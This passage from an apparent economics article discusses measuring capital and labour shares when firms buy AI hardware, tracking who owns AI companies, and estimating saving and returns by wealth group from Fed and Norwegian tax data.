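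Suppose a company produces $100 of output, pays $60 in wages and needs $10 to replace equipment. After replacement costs, its owners get $30 of the remaining $90, or 33%. The company then buys AI hardware and still produces $100, but it now pays $55 in wages and needs $20 for replacement. The owners get $25 of the remaining $80, or 31%. The gross capital share, measured before replacement costs, rises from 40% to 45% while the owners' net share falls. A net share for companies alone would also leave out the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves.

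Who owns the capital also matters. The Distributional Financial Accounts already track stock ownership by wealth group, though the figures between surveys are partly forecasts. Ownership of private AI companies is harder to track because outsiders rarely learn who holds how much. Growiec and colleagues note that start-up ownership is even more concentrated than ownership of public stocks. If the AI companies sell shares to the public, their filings will list the largest holders. The shares held in ordinary retirement accounts and by foreigners would also be worth tracking.

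The most direct replacement for the spending share would be saving by wealth group, which statisticians could estimate from the Fed's accounts without data on purchases. If a group's wealth rises from $50 trillion to $55 trillion in a year, and higher asset prices account for $4 trillion of that, the group saved about $1 trillion. Gifts, inheritances and movement of people between groups complicate the estimate. A bigger problem is that the calculation has to assume everyone's stocks rose by the same percentage. If the rich hold the stocks that rose most, some of their investment gains will be counted as saving.

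The long tail of capital income in Gaillard and colleagues' data suggests that the rich earn higher returns on their wealth, so returns would need to be measured separately for each wealth group. Wossnig takes the figure for differences in returns from a study by Andreas Fagereng and colleagues, which used tax records of Norwegian households' wealth. Norway has these records because it taxes wealth every year. The United States has no such tax or records.
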